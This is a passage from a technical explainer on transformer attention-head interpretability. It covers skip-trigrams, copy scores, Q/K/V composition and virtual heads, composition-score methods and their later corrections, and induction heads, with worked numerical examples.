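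A list of skip-trigrams still doesn't fully describe a one-layer model, because attention weights sum to one and a token's weight therefore depends on every other token the head could attend to. If "keep" scores 9 before normalisation and the rest of the text scores 1 in total, "keep" gets the weight of 0.9. Adding one more token that scores 90 reduces that weight to 0.09 and the effect of "keep" on "mind" from 2.7 to 0.27. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in a footnote.

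Competition also lets heads do things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Imagine a language with only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, in which the model has to choose between T and F after Q. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the amounts by which each letter's skip-trigrams favour T, and $k$ the contribution from Q itself. The correct answers require

$$a+c+k>0,\quad b+d+k>0,\quad a+d+k<0,\quad b+c+k<0 .$$

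The first two left-hand sides add up to $a+b+c+d+2k$, and so do the last two, so this total would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. Two heads together can still solve the task. The first attends to B whenever B is present and then adds nothing; otherwise it attends to C, promoting T, or to D, promoting F. The second attends to A whenever A is present and then adds nothing; otherwise it attends to C, promoting F, or to D, promoting T.

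Heads do learn this kind of rule in at least one toy setting. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a trained one-layer model with two heads that solves its task perfectly, apparently through nested if-else conditions. In this model, what one head should write depends on tokens it does not attend to. It is still unclear how common this is in language models.

### Testing a head for copying

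Even without competition, the tables are too big for anyone to go through. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to that of a huge linear regression, in which every weight has a clear meaning but nobody can hold them all in mind. So they looked for a number to summarise a head, and began with copying.

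Their test for copying uses the eigenvalues of the expanded OV matrix, $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$. If $Mv = \lambda v$ for a real, positive $\lambda$, then $v$ is a combination of tokens that raises the logits of that same combination. The tokens might be plural nouns, or one word with different capitalisation. A random matrix should have as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones, while a matrix that copies every token should have positive ones. Although $M$ is large, its eigenvalues take little compute to find, because the non-zero ones are those of the 64 × 64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which has at most 64.

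By this measure 10 of the 12 heads in one one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the largest entries. But positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $M$ are 1 and 2, since they add up to 3 and multiply to 2. Both are positive, yet the first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The eigenvectors are $(1,-1)$ and $(2,-3)$, which point in almost the same direction, and the first token is $3(1,-1) - (2,-3)$. $M$ leaves the first term unchanged and doubles the second, so the first entry changes from $3 - 2 = 1$ to $3 - 4 = -1$.

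If the matrix's eigenvalues have a positive sum, tokens raise their own logits on average, because that sum equals the sum of the diagonal, which holds each token's effect on its own logit. Elhage and colleagues also checked the diagonals directly and measured how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures gave consistent results, but none of them fully captures copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy gender, number or tense from nearby words without necessarily copying the tokens themselves. Later work on GPT-2 small uses a different copy score, based on whether a head's output ranks the attended name highly.

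### Position, and heads at rest

The QK table so far contains only tokens, but heads also respond to position. Including GPT-2's position vectors $p_i$ expands the score into four products. One is the token table, and another, $p_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, p_j$, depends only on the positions. A few heads in the one-layer models relied mainly on position, including one that attended to the current or previous token whatever it was.

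Rotary position embeddings, an alternative to position vectors, put the distance inside the QK circuit. The model rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and the score becomes

$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{\tau} W_K\, x_j ,$$

where $R_\tau$ is a rotation set by the distance $\tau$ between the two positions. Suppose a two-dimensional query and key are both $(1,0)$ and each step of distance rotates by 60 degrees. The score is 1 at distance zero, 0.5 at one, −0.5 at two and −1 at three, for the same pair of tokens. A head then has a different QK table for every distance. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found this dependence in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces and measured how each query piece interacts with each key piece. Some pairs had much the same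 effect at any distance, while others raised attention to nearby tokens and did little, or the reverse, further away.

Scores also have no absolute scale. Adding a constant to all the scores for one current token leaves the softmax unchanged, so an entry can be judged large only relative to the entries for the other tokens available at that point. Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalise the table across current tokens, and Bushnaq and colleagues had to standardise their measure before comparing heads.

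Attention patterns can also mislead when no token is relevant to a head. The weights must still sum to one, so many heads put most of their attention on a default position, often the first token. The value vector there is usually small, so little information moves. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector, $A_{ij}\lVert v_j\rVert$. If the first token has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, and another token has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 5, the products are 0.08 and 1. The other token contributes more, although the attention weights alone would highlight the first.

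### Attention weights as explanations

Researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's output before anyone split heads into circuits. Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the weights show which words caused a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. They tested mostly BiLSTMs on classification, question answering and inference between sentences. BiLSTMs are recurrent networks that process a sentence in both directions, and in these models an attention layer then combines the results.

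Neither expectation held up well. The average rank correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights that left the output nearly unchanged. For one negative film review, the trained model attended strongly to "waste". Moving the weight to other words, including "was", did not change the prediction.

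*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objected that this search for alternative attention weights detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. Typing in weights by hand doesn't show that a trained model could produce them. A stricter test is to train a second model to make the same predictions with different attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports such models for classification, but the method failed to produce different attention for question answering and inference. The original result therefore looks less general, though a failed search can't show that no alternative exists.

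The QK and OV split explains much of the disagreement. In a one-layer attention-only model, a token's contribution through a head is its attention weight times an entry in the OV table, so a token with a weight of 0.6 contributes nothing to a logit if its OV entry is zero. Elhage and colleagues argue that attention patterns are straightforward to interpret when heads act alone, and that the OV circuit supplies the rest of the explanation. The patterns become harder to interpret when heads feed other heads, because the vector at a position then holds information from elsewhere in the text.

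Jain and Wallace's comparison fits this account. A BiLSTM has already mixed the whole sentence into each word's vector, so "was" may well carry the review's negative tone. When they replaced it with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Transformers beyond the first layer are more like the BiLSTM, since attention has already mixed information between words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an "a" where an earlier head had moved information about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08, so the head was responding to the countries and not to the word "a".

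### Is a single head the right unit?

Treating each head as one mechanism is sometimes wrong. Luger and colleagues examined an early head that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, it also attended from the second part of a split year to the first (from "776" to "1" in 1776) and between the parts of long words. Its queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which makes it fairly clear that the head was doing three unrelated jobs. The description of the year behaviour was also too simple, because the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit the examples had not suggested.

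A head can do several jobs because its output has many dimensions, so it can write different results in different directions. A neuron always writes along one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. *Beyond Components* divides heads and MLP layers into orthogonal singular directions and reports independent computations within a single head.

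Earlier work had linked another head to multiple-choice answers, but it copied whatever content the model had marked as relevant. Its activations formed one continuous cloud rather than separate groups. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single, general function, but they could not define that function precisely enough to test it on every example.

The opposite problem is a job spread over several heads. In the model Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the head that most clearly attends to the previous token puts only about 60% of its attention there, and other heads in the same layer also attend to recent tokens. When the researchers removed one piece of the layer's query weights, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. The heads seem to take in somewhat different information from those tokens, though the evidence is weak. If so, the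 job may be spread out because the rank limit lets a single head pass on only a small part of the vector at the previous position.

A month later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed case of an attention feature spread across heads in a real language model. The two findings are compatible, because Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only in the group, and Bushnaq and colleagues' main head is recognisable by itself.

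*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) studies small transformers whose correct computation is known in advance. The training sequences come from several independent hidden processes, called factors. To predict the next symbol, the model has to keep a separate running estimate for each factor, and it stores these estimates in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes ways to check for such subspaces, such as varying one factor at a time and testing whether the resulting directions overlap.

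One might expect a separate head for each factor. The ICML experiments found that the model doesn't need this, because a factor's update constrains only the sum over heads. In a simplified case where head $h$ scales factor $f$ by a number $g^h_f$, the total contribution of position $j$ to that factor at position $i$ is

$$\sum_h A^h_{ij}\, g^h_f .$$

If the correct total is 0.6, one head can produce it with an attention weight of 0.6 and a scale of 1. Two heads with weights of 0.8 and 0.4 and a scale of 0.5 each give the same total, though neither attention pattern shows 0.6. The same two heads can contribute to another factor with different scales. In the experiments, some heads specialised in one factor, some shared a factor, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the process that generated the data, the number of heads and the course of training. The paper proposes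 a measure, effective subspace attention, that combines attention patterns with the OV circuits to recover each subspace's total. It did so even where the individual patterns were illegible, but the factors in these models were already known. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the subspaces.

If many combinations of head outputs give the same sum, different training runs might produce different combinations. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared independently initialised runs and found that heads in the middle layers were the least consistent, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. This would happen if training constrained the sum more tightly than each head's contribution to it, though other explanations are possible. A description of "head 9.6" may therefore apply only to the trained model it was based on.

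Some behaviours still use different heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks. In one set of comparisons, MLP layers made up most of the components that the circuits shared. Attention heads appeared mainly among the components that belonged to only one of the two tasks, at least in the larger circuits.

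## How attention heads feed one another

From the second layer on, an attention head's input includes what heads in earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three kinds by where the earlier output enters the later head. In Q-composition it enters the query, which changes which keys the current position matches. In K-composition it enters the keys, which changes how well earlier positions match that query. In V-composition it enters the values, which changes the information the later head moves but not where it attends. The same pair of heads can compose in all three ways at once. Without composition, a second attention layer would only give the model more skip-trigrams.

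### Four parts of an attention score

Take an attention-only model and, for now, a single head in its first layer. After that layer the vector at position $i$ is $x_i = e_i + g_i$, where $e_i$ is the starting vector and $g_i$ is the head's output. The score with which a second-layer head at position $i$ attends to position $j$ is then a sum of four terms:

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \underbrace{e_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{neither side}} + \underbrace{g_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{query side}} + \underbrace{e_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j}_{\text{key side}} + \underbrace{g_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j}_{\text{both sides}} .$$

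Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the starting vectors use only the first, and the first-layer head writes only to the second. Let $e_i = e_j = (1,0)$, $g_i = (0,1)$, $g_j = (0,3)$ and

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The four terms are 0.5, 1, 6 and 0, so the score is 7.5. An analyst who looked only at the token table from the one-layer model would have expected 0.5. With 12 heads in the first layer, the query and key sides each have 13 sources, so the score has 169 terms: one with no first-layer head, 12 with a head only on the query side, 12 with a head only on the key side and 144 with a head on both.

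Writing out $g_j$ shows what the key side adds. If the first head has pattern $A^1$ and output matrix $W^1_{OV}$, the term is

$$\sum_{k \le j} A^1_{jk}\; e_i^{\top}\, W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV}\, e_k .$$

K-composition compares the tokens at $i$ and $k$, but adds the result to the score for a third position, $j$. The later head can therefore attend from $i$ to $j$ because of the token at $k$, which the earlier head attended to from $j$. Induction heads depend on this. A head in a one-layer model cannot do it, because its score for $j$ depends only on the tokens at $i$ and $j$ and their positions.

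### Virtual attention heads

V-composition has a simpler form. With the attention patterns frozen, the part of the second head's output that comes through the first head is

$$\sum_j A^2_{ij} W^2_{OV} \sum_k A^1_{jk} W^1_{OV}\, e_k = \sum_k (A^2A^1)_{ik}\; W^2_{OV} W^1_{OV}\, e_k .$$

This is the formula for a single head with the pattern $A^2A^1$ and the matrix $W^2_{OV}W^1_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Suppose both heads put a weight of 0.8 on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one. The virtual head then puts 0.64 on the token two back, 0.32 on the previous token and 0.04 on the current one. These weights sum to one, as a real head's do.

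Q- and K-composition do not reduce to one head in this way. They add terms to the later head's attention scores before the softmax, so they change how that head divides its attention. The later head might then move information from a position without moving any of the first head's output.

Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and suggested that virtual heads might already do that. A head that finds the subject of a clause, combined with one that finds the previous clause, could find the subject of the previous clause. They also thought virtual heads might suit small tasks that don't need all 64 dimensions of a real head, such as checking whether a text is in the past tense.

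There are a great many virtual heads. In an attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a route from token to logits can skip each layer or pass through one of its heads. With the patterns frozen, that gives

$$13^{12} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{13}$$

terms. One is the direct path, 144 pass through one head, 9,504 through two and 380,160 through three. About 38% pass through a head in every layer. These terms are far from independent, because all of them come from the weights and patterns of the same 144 heads, and the count does not show how much any of them contributes.

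### Ablating routes by length

Nobody can ablate trillions of terms one by one, and most of them never appear as separate vectors in the running model. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove all the routes above a given length together:

1. Run the model and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. The logits now come from the direct path alone.
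3. Run it again with the same patterns. Each head adds the output it saved in the previous run, and the new output is saved for the next one. The logits now include routes through one head.
4. Repeat the third step. Each repetition allows routes to pass through one more head.

The change in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the routes that the later run adds, which pass through one more head. To see why this works, suppose the residual stream holds a single number. The embedding is 1, the first head multiplies its input by 0.5, and the second multiplies its input by 0.4. The full model gives $1.5 \times 1.4 = 2.1$. In step 2 the stream stays at 1, and the saved outputs are 0.5 and 0.4. In step 3 the final stream is $1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9$. The second head receives 1.5 in that run and saves 0.6, so the next run gives $1 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1$. The last increase, 0.2, is the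 virtual head's contribution.

In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that the virtual heads together had only a small marginal effect on the loss. They concluded that an analyst of this model should focus on the individual second-layer heads. Measuring the combined effect gives better evidence than inspecting virtual heads one at a time, since many small terms could add up to a large one. But every run uses attention patterns from the intact model, which still include the effects of Q- and K-composition. The result is therefore evidence only against the importance of V-composition, and Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

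### Scoring a connection from the weights

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrix through which one head writes, $W$, by the matrix through which a later head takes in information, $R$. Their composition score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $W$ is always the earlier head's $W_{OV}$, and $R$ depends on the kind of composition:

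| Kind | $R$, from the later head |
|---|---|
| Q-composition | $W_{QK}^{\top}$ |
| K-composition | $W_{QK}$ |
| V-composition | $W_{OV}$ |

Take a head that writes only along $(1,0,0)$ and a later head whose key responds only to the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Let $b$ be the direction to which the first head responds and $q$ the direction that the later head's query uses, both of length one. Then

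$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix} b^{\top}, \qquad R = q\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad RW = 0.6\, q\, b^{\top},$$

and the score is 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The direction $b$ has no effect on it. If no text ever produced a vector with a component along $b$, the first head would never write anything, and the score would still be 0.6. The score measures a connection that the weights allow, whether or not the model uses it.

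A score should also be compared with chance. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, proves that if one head's directions are rotated at random relative to the other's, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. A typical chance score is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In three dimensions that is 0.58, so the 0.6 above is close to chance. In GPT-2 small it is 0.036, so a score of 0.6 would be about 17 times chance.

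Heads that use many directions cannot score near 1 even when they match perfectly. Wang shows that

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl},$$

where $q_l$ is the share of the first head's squared weight on its $l$-th output direction, $p_k$ is the same for the later head's $k$-th input direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the two. If two heads use the same 64 directions with equal strength, $C^2$ is $1/64$ and the score is only 0.125.

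The both-sides terms in the attention score don't have to be searched separately. Their matrix contains both the $RW$ product for K-composition and the one for Q-composition, so their normalised size cannot exceed either composition score. Wang found that, across the 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, this size was at most 0.35 times the smaller of the two scores.

### The 2021 result and its correction

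Elhage and colleagues computed these scores for the two-layer model and subtracted the amount expected by chance. Their diagram showed only one kind of composition. A single first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, fed the keys of several second-layer heads, all of them induction heads. Most of the other heads did not seem to compose with one another.

They later found a bug in the library that produced the diagram. For speed, the library reordered products of matrices. Reordering is safe for the trace and the non-zero eigenvalues, which are the same for $AB$ and $BA$, but the Frobenius norm can change. For example, with

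$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

$AB$ is zero, but $BA$ has a norm of 1. For K-composition, the library computed a norm such as $\lVert W_K W_O W_V W_Q^{\top}\rVert_F$ instead of $\lVert W_Q^{\top} W_K W_O W_V\rVert_F$. This happened to measure how far the later head's query draws on the same subspace as the information the earlier head moved. An induction head's query should do that, so the faulty score strongly highlighted induction heads and hid other composition.

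The corrected diagram still shows the connection from the previous-token head, but also more composition elsewhere. The main addition is that two of the induction heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The claim that most heads work alone is now weaker because it depended on the faulty diagram. The finding about virtual heads is more secure because the ablation did not use composition scores.

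Even when computed correctly, the score can miss connections. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, tried it on another two-layer attention-only model. The strongest induction head had a high K-composition score with one of the two strongest previous-token heads but a low score with the other, and many unrelated pairs of heads had fairly large scores.

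### Low-rank channels in GPT-2 small

The problem is worse in GPT-2 small. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) took pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact and found that the pairs' composition scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads. They suspected that the heads communicate through only a few directions, which the rest of each matrix obscures.

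They therefore split each head's matrix with the singular value decomposition,

$$W = \sum_{n} s_n\, u_n v_n^{\top},$$

which writes it as a sum of up to 64 pieces. Each piece responds to one direction, $v_n$, and writes along one direction, $u_n$, with strength $s_n$. They then scored the pieces separately. The formula for $C^2$ shows why this can help. If two heads have 64 equally strong directions each and share just one, the shared direction adds $1/4096$ to $C^2$, less than a fifth of the chance level of $1/768$. Scored alone against the whole later head, the piece that writes along it gives $1/64$, or 12 times chance.

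Merullo and colleagues applied this to the heads that help GPT-2 small choose "Mary" over "John". Head 9.9 copies a name to the output, and four "inhibition heads" in layers 7 and 8 reduce its attention to the repeated name. One piece of head 8.6 had a Q-composition score with head 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's pieces. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant piece each. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, fed the inhibition heads through V-composition, mainly via two pieces.

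To check that these pieces matter, Merullo and colleagues deleted them from the weights and measured head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the wrong one. Deleting the highest-scoring piece of one head usually reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, although deleting head 7.3's piece had little effect. When they kept only the highest-scoring piece of each inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to about 0.3. It fell to 0.04 when they instead kept only the piece with the largest singular value. The direction in which a head writes most strongly therefore may not be the one it uses to influence another head.

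In this case, the signal passed between the heads concerns the order of the names. Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its channel's direction, which removed any information about the names themselves. The sign of the multiple determined whether head 9.9 avoided the first name or the second.

They then gave the model a list of objects followed by a second list with one missing, and asked for the missing one. By adjusting three channel directions together, they could steer head 9.9 to different items, but the regions that selected each item became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% when they set the directions according to the correct answer's position. This shows that the channel helps select items, but because the intervention used the correct answer, it doesn't show that the model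 could have used the channel so well unaided.

The method did not find such a channel for K-composition, as no piece stood out between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. Yet for every induction head in GPT-2 small, Wang's scores for the whole matrices rank 4.11 first among the heads that feed its keys. Both results would make sense if this connection used many directions. An induction head has to match almost any token, and one or two directions could hardly encode so many tokens, whereas a choice between two names needs only one direction.

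Merullo and colleagues knew in advance which heads to examine. When they searched for other inputs to head 9.9, the strongest was a piece of head 8.3, but deleting that piece changed the attention difference by less than 0.01. Further tests suggested that head 8.3 marks plausible continuations, such as "pork" after "eating", though its effect on head 9.9 was inconsistent. They could not apply their Q- and K-composition scores to models with rotary position embeddings, because the QK matrix in those models changes with the distance between tokens.

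### Comparing every pair of heads

Wang scored every possible connection in seven models, including GPT-2 small and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs had a K-composition score at least two standard deviations above chance, and 34% were at least that far below it. For V-composition, 25% were that far above chance and 65% that far below. The other models showed a similar imbalance. This is consistent with the weak virtual heads in the two-layer model, but Wang does not give a definite explanation.

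These departures from chance come from training. Before training, only 2% to 3% of pairs lay outside the limits on either side. In two Pythia models, high scores appeared within the first thousand steps, while unusually low ones appeared later.

Nearly half of all pairs in GPT-2 small beat the random baseline, so beating it is weak evidence for a particular connection. Wang instead compared each pair with others of the same kind and the same distance between layers, and kept 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. The resulting graph divided into groups of heads, and one group of 30 contained all five of the model's induction heads. Fixing the outputs of those 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to predict a repeated random sequence. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed 1.9%, and doing it to the five induction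 heads alone removed 60.8%. These results support the grouping but do not test the individual connections inside it.

Yamagiwa and colleagues object to the composition score itself, because it gives most weight to directions with large singular values. Their alternative, the projection kernel, compares only the subspaces. For K-composition, it takes the 64-dimensional subspace to which one head writes and the one from which the later head's key draws, and computes

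$$\text{PK} = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_m ,$$

where the $\theta_m$ are the angles between best-matching directions in the two subspaces. If the subspaces share 10 dimensions and are otherwise at right angles, PK is 10. Two random subspaces in GPT-2 small average $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

They tested whether high-ranking pairs contain the 36 heads they had labelled with a known role, mostly in choosing between names. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. For V-composition, however, three other similarity measures scored higher than both. The test also counts a real connection used for another task as an error, so it favours measures that find this one circuit. Even the 30 highest-ranked connections of each kind omit some known ones, such as those from repeated-token heads to the keys of inhibition heads.

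Across all pairs, the two measures largely agree, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting pairs that are extreme on either measure lowers the correlation by itself, but the two measures still produce quite different lists of the strongest connections.

### Following the signal on real text

None of these scores shows whether a connection carries anything on a given prompt. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) uses activations to check this. On the sentences about two names, simply tracking the flow of information implicated most of the earlier heads, so the method breaks a later head's inputs into the singular directions of its QK matrix. Only a few directions matter for a given attention score, so the method discards the rest as noise and traces the score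 to the earlier heads that wrote along those few. Most of the connections it found in GPT-2 affected the model's performance on the task.

Activity alone is weaker evidence that one head feeds another. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) computes a different kind of "composition score" from the sizes of two heads' outputs over successive steps of generated text. Two heads could score highly because they respond to the same input, even if neither feeds the other. Interventions can separate these cases. For example, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) separately ablates the query, key and value pathways between the layers of a two-layer model to find which ones are necessary.

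## Induction heads: the standard example of composition

A phrase that has already appeared in a text is easier to predict the second time. Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer models predict such repeats with a pair of heads joined by K-composition. A previous-token head in the first layer feeds an induction head in the second, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

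Take the sequence A B C A, after which the model should predict B.

1. At B, the previous-token head attends to the first A and adds a vector that records "A came before". At C it records that B came before, and at the second A that C came before.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes its query from the token A. It computes its keys from the vectors that the previous-token head added, so the key at B matches.
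3. The induction head attends to B, and its OV circuit raises the logit of B.

If the match scores 4 and the other three positions score 0, the attention weight on B is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+3} = \frac{54.6}{57.6} \approx 0.948 .$$

If full attention to B would add 5 to its logit, the head adds about 4.7. In a longer text with 999 other positions scoring zero, the same score would give B a weight of only 0.05. The match would need a score of about 9.8 to restore that weight to 0.948.

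When the previous-token head works perfectly, the K-composition term in the score between positions $i$ and $j$ reduces to

$$e_i^{\top}\, W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV}\, e_{j-1},$$

which compares the current token with the token before position $j$. The token at $j$ itself plays no part in the match and matters only for the copying. The rule therefore works for any A and B, whereas a copying head in a one-layer model has to rely on learned statistics about which tokens tend to follow which. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first position in the text and adds almost nothing.

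The first A determines where the induction head attends, although the head barely attends to A itself. Elhage and colleagues note that gradient-based measures of importance could miss this too. The derivative of an attention weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is at most 0.25 and only 0.05 when $a$ is 0.948. The first A can therefore seem less important by these measures as the head's attention weight on B approaches 1.

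### A second method, using positions

A model can get the same result through Q-composition. In the sequence A B C A, a first-layer head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position embedding, so the stream at the second A holds "position 1". The induction head's query shifts this position forward by one and matches the key at position 2, where B is. With sinusoidal position embeddings, the shift is a rotation, which a fixed weight matrix can perform.

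Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report evidence of this "pointer-arithmetic" method in GPT-2. The method requires a head to copy position information from the residual stream. The models trained for the two Anthropic papers keep that information out of the stream by adding it only to the inputs of queries and keys, and rotary embeddings also keep it out. *induction heads illustrated*, a walkthrough on the Alignment Forum, notes that such models might still compute positions internally and use the method, but its author knew of no evidence that any do. The walkthrough also says that induction heads of this kind seem to form less easily. The second head's attention pattern looks the same under both methods, so researchers can't tell from that pattern alone which one a model uses.

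### Checks on the first induction heads

Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help predict such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier copy.

Their other check used the weights. If the account is right, the product $W^2_{QK}W^1_{OV}$ should match tokens with themselves, and the induction head's OV circuit should copy tokens. Both expanded matrices should then have mostly positive eigenvalues. When Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by these two measures, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are positive. They had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, but that didn't guarantee this result, because a large product can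 have eigenvalues of either sign and strong K-composition implies nothing about the OV circuit.

Neither check measures how much of the heads' behaviour the simple rule covers. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tested this in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group trained similar two-layer models and replaced the heads' attention scores with idealised ones. For the previous-token head, attending exactly to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating that head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered only about 65%. Adding matches on the last two tokens recovered another 10%. The three-step algorithm therefore describes the previous-token head well but the induction head incompletely. Researchers later examined this gap with path patching.

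### Why one layer is not enough

A one-layer model has no composition, so no single head in it can implement the rule, but several heads together might still manage it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that they can't unless the layer is large. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision does this correctly for every sequence of length $n$, even with only three symbols, then

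$$hmp = \Omega(n),$$

which means that the product has to grow at least in proportion to $n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has $k$ bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, from which he has to work out the bit at his number. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits. Now put Alice's bits in the even places of a sequence. In the odd places, Bob puts a question mark before the bit he needs and zeros elsewhere, with another question mark at the very end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 2, the sequence is

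$$0\;\; \mathbf{1}\;\; ?\;\; \mathbf{0}\;\; 0\;\; \mathbf{1}\;\; ?$$

and the correct output at the final question mark is 0, the bit Bob wants. A head's output there is a weighted average to which every position contributes separately. Alice can therefore summarise all her positions by their average value vector and their total weight, which takes roughly $mp$ bits per head. Bob adds his own positions and computes the answer. The whole message has about $hmp$ bits, so $hmp$ must be at least $k$, up to a constant, and $k$ is $(n-1)/2$.

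The argument does not apply to two-layer transformers because the first layer can combine each bit with the symbol before it. For an alphabet of at most $n$ symbols, a two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows with $\log n$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends this to induction heads that match the last $k$ tokens instead of just the last one. Earlier constructions used three layers with one head each, and the paper proves that two layers suffice.

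The bound doesn't rule out a wide one-layer model that solves the task. At 16 bits per number, 12 heads of 64 numbers each give Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models 12,288 bits, while their context of 2,048 tokens requires a message of only about 1,000 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why those models had no induction heads. It also doesn't apply to a model that is right on most ordinary text but fails on some sequences. Adding an MLP layer after the attention layer would not get around the bound, because the proof allows any function of the attention layer's output. Evidence about trained models has to come from experiments, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier ones in which two-layer transformers learned the task and one-layer transformers struggled to.

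### The claim about in-context learning

Language models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues call this improvement in-context learning and measure it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. The term often refers more narrowly to learning a task, such as translation, from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that induction heads account for most in-context learning, even in large models. The heads they have in mind can match and copy approximately as well as exactly, completing a pattern from something similar earlier in the text.

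"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studies 34 transformers, mostly in three groups: attention-only models with one to six layers, models of the same depths with MLP layers, and full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Because the weights of models with MLP layers are hard to interpret, the paper defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that following token's logit.

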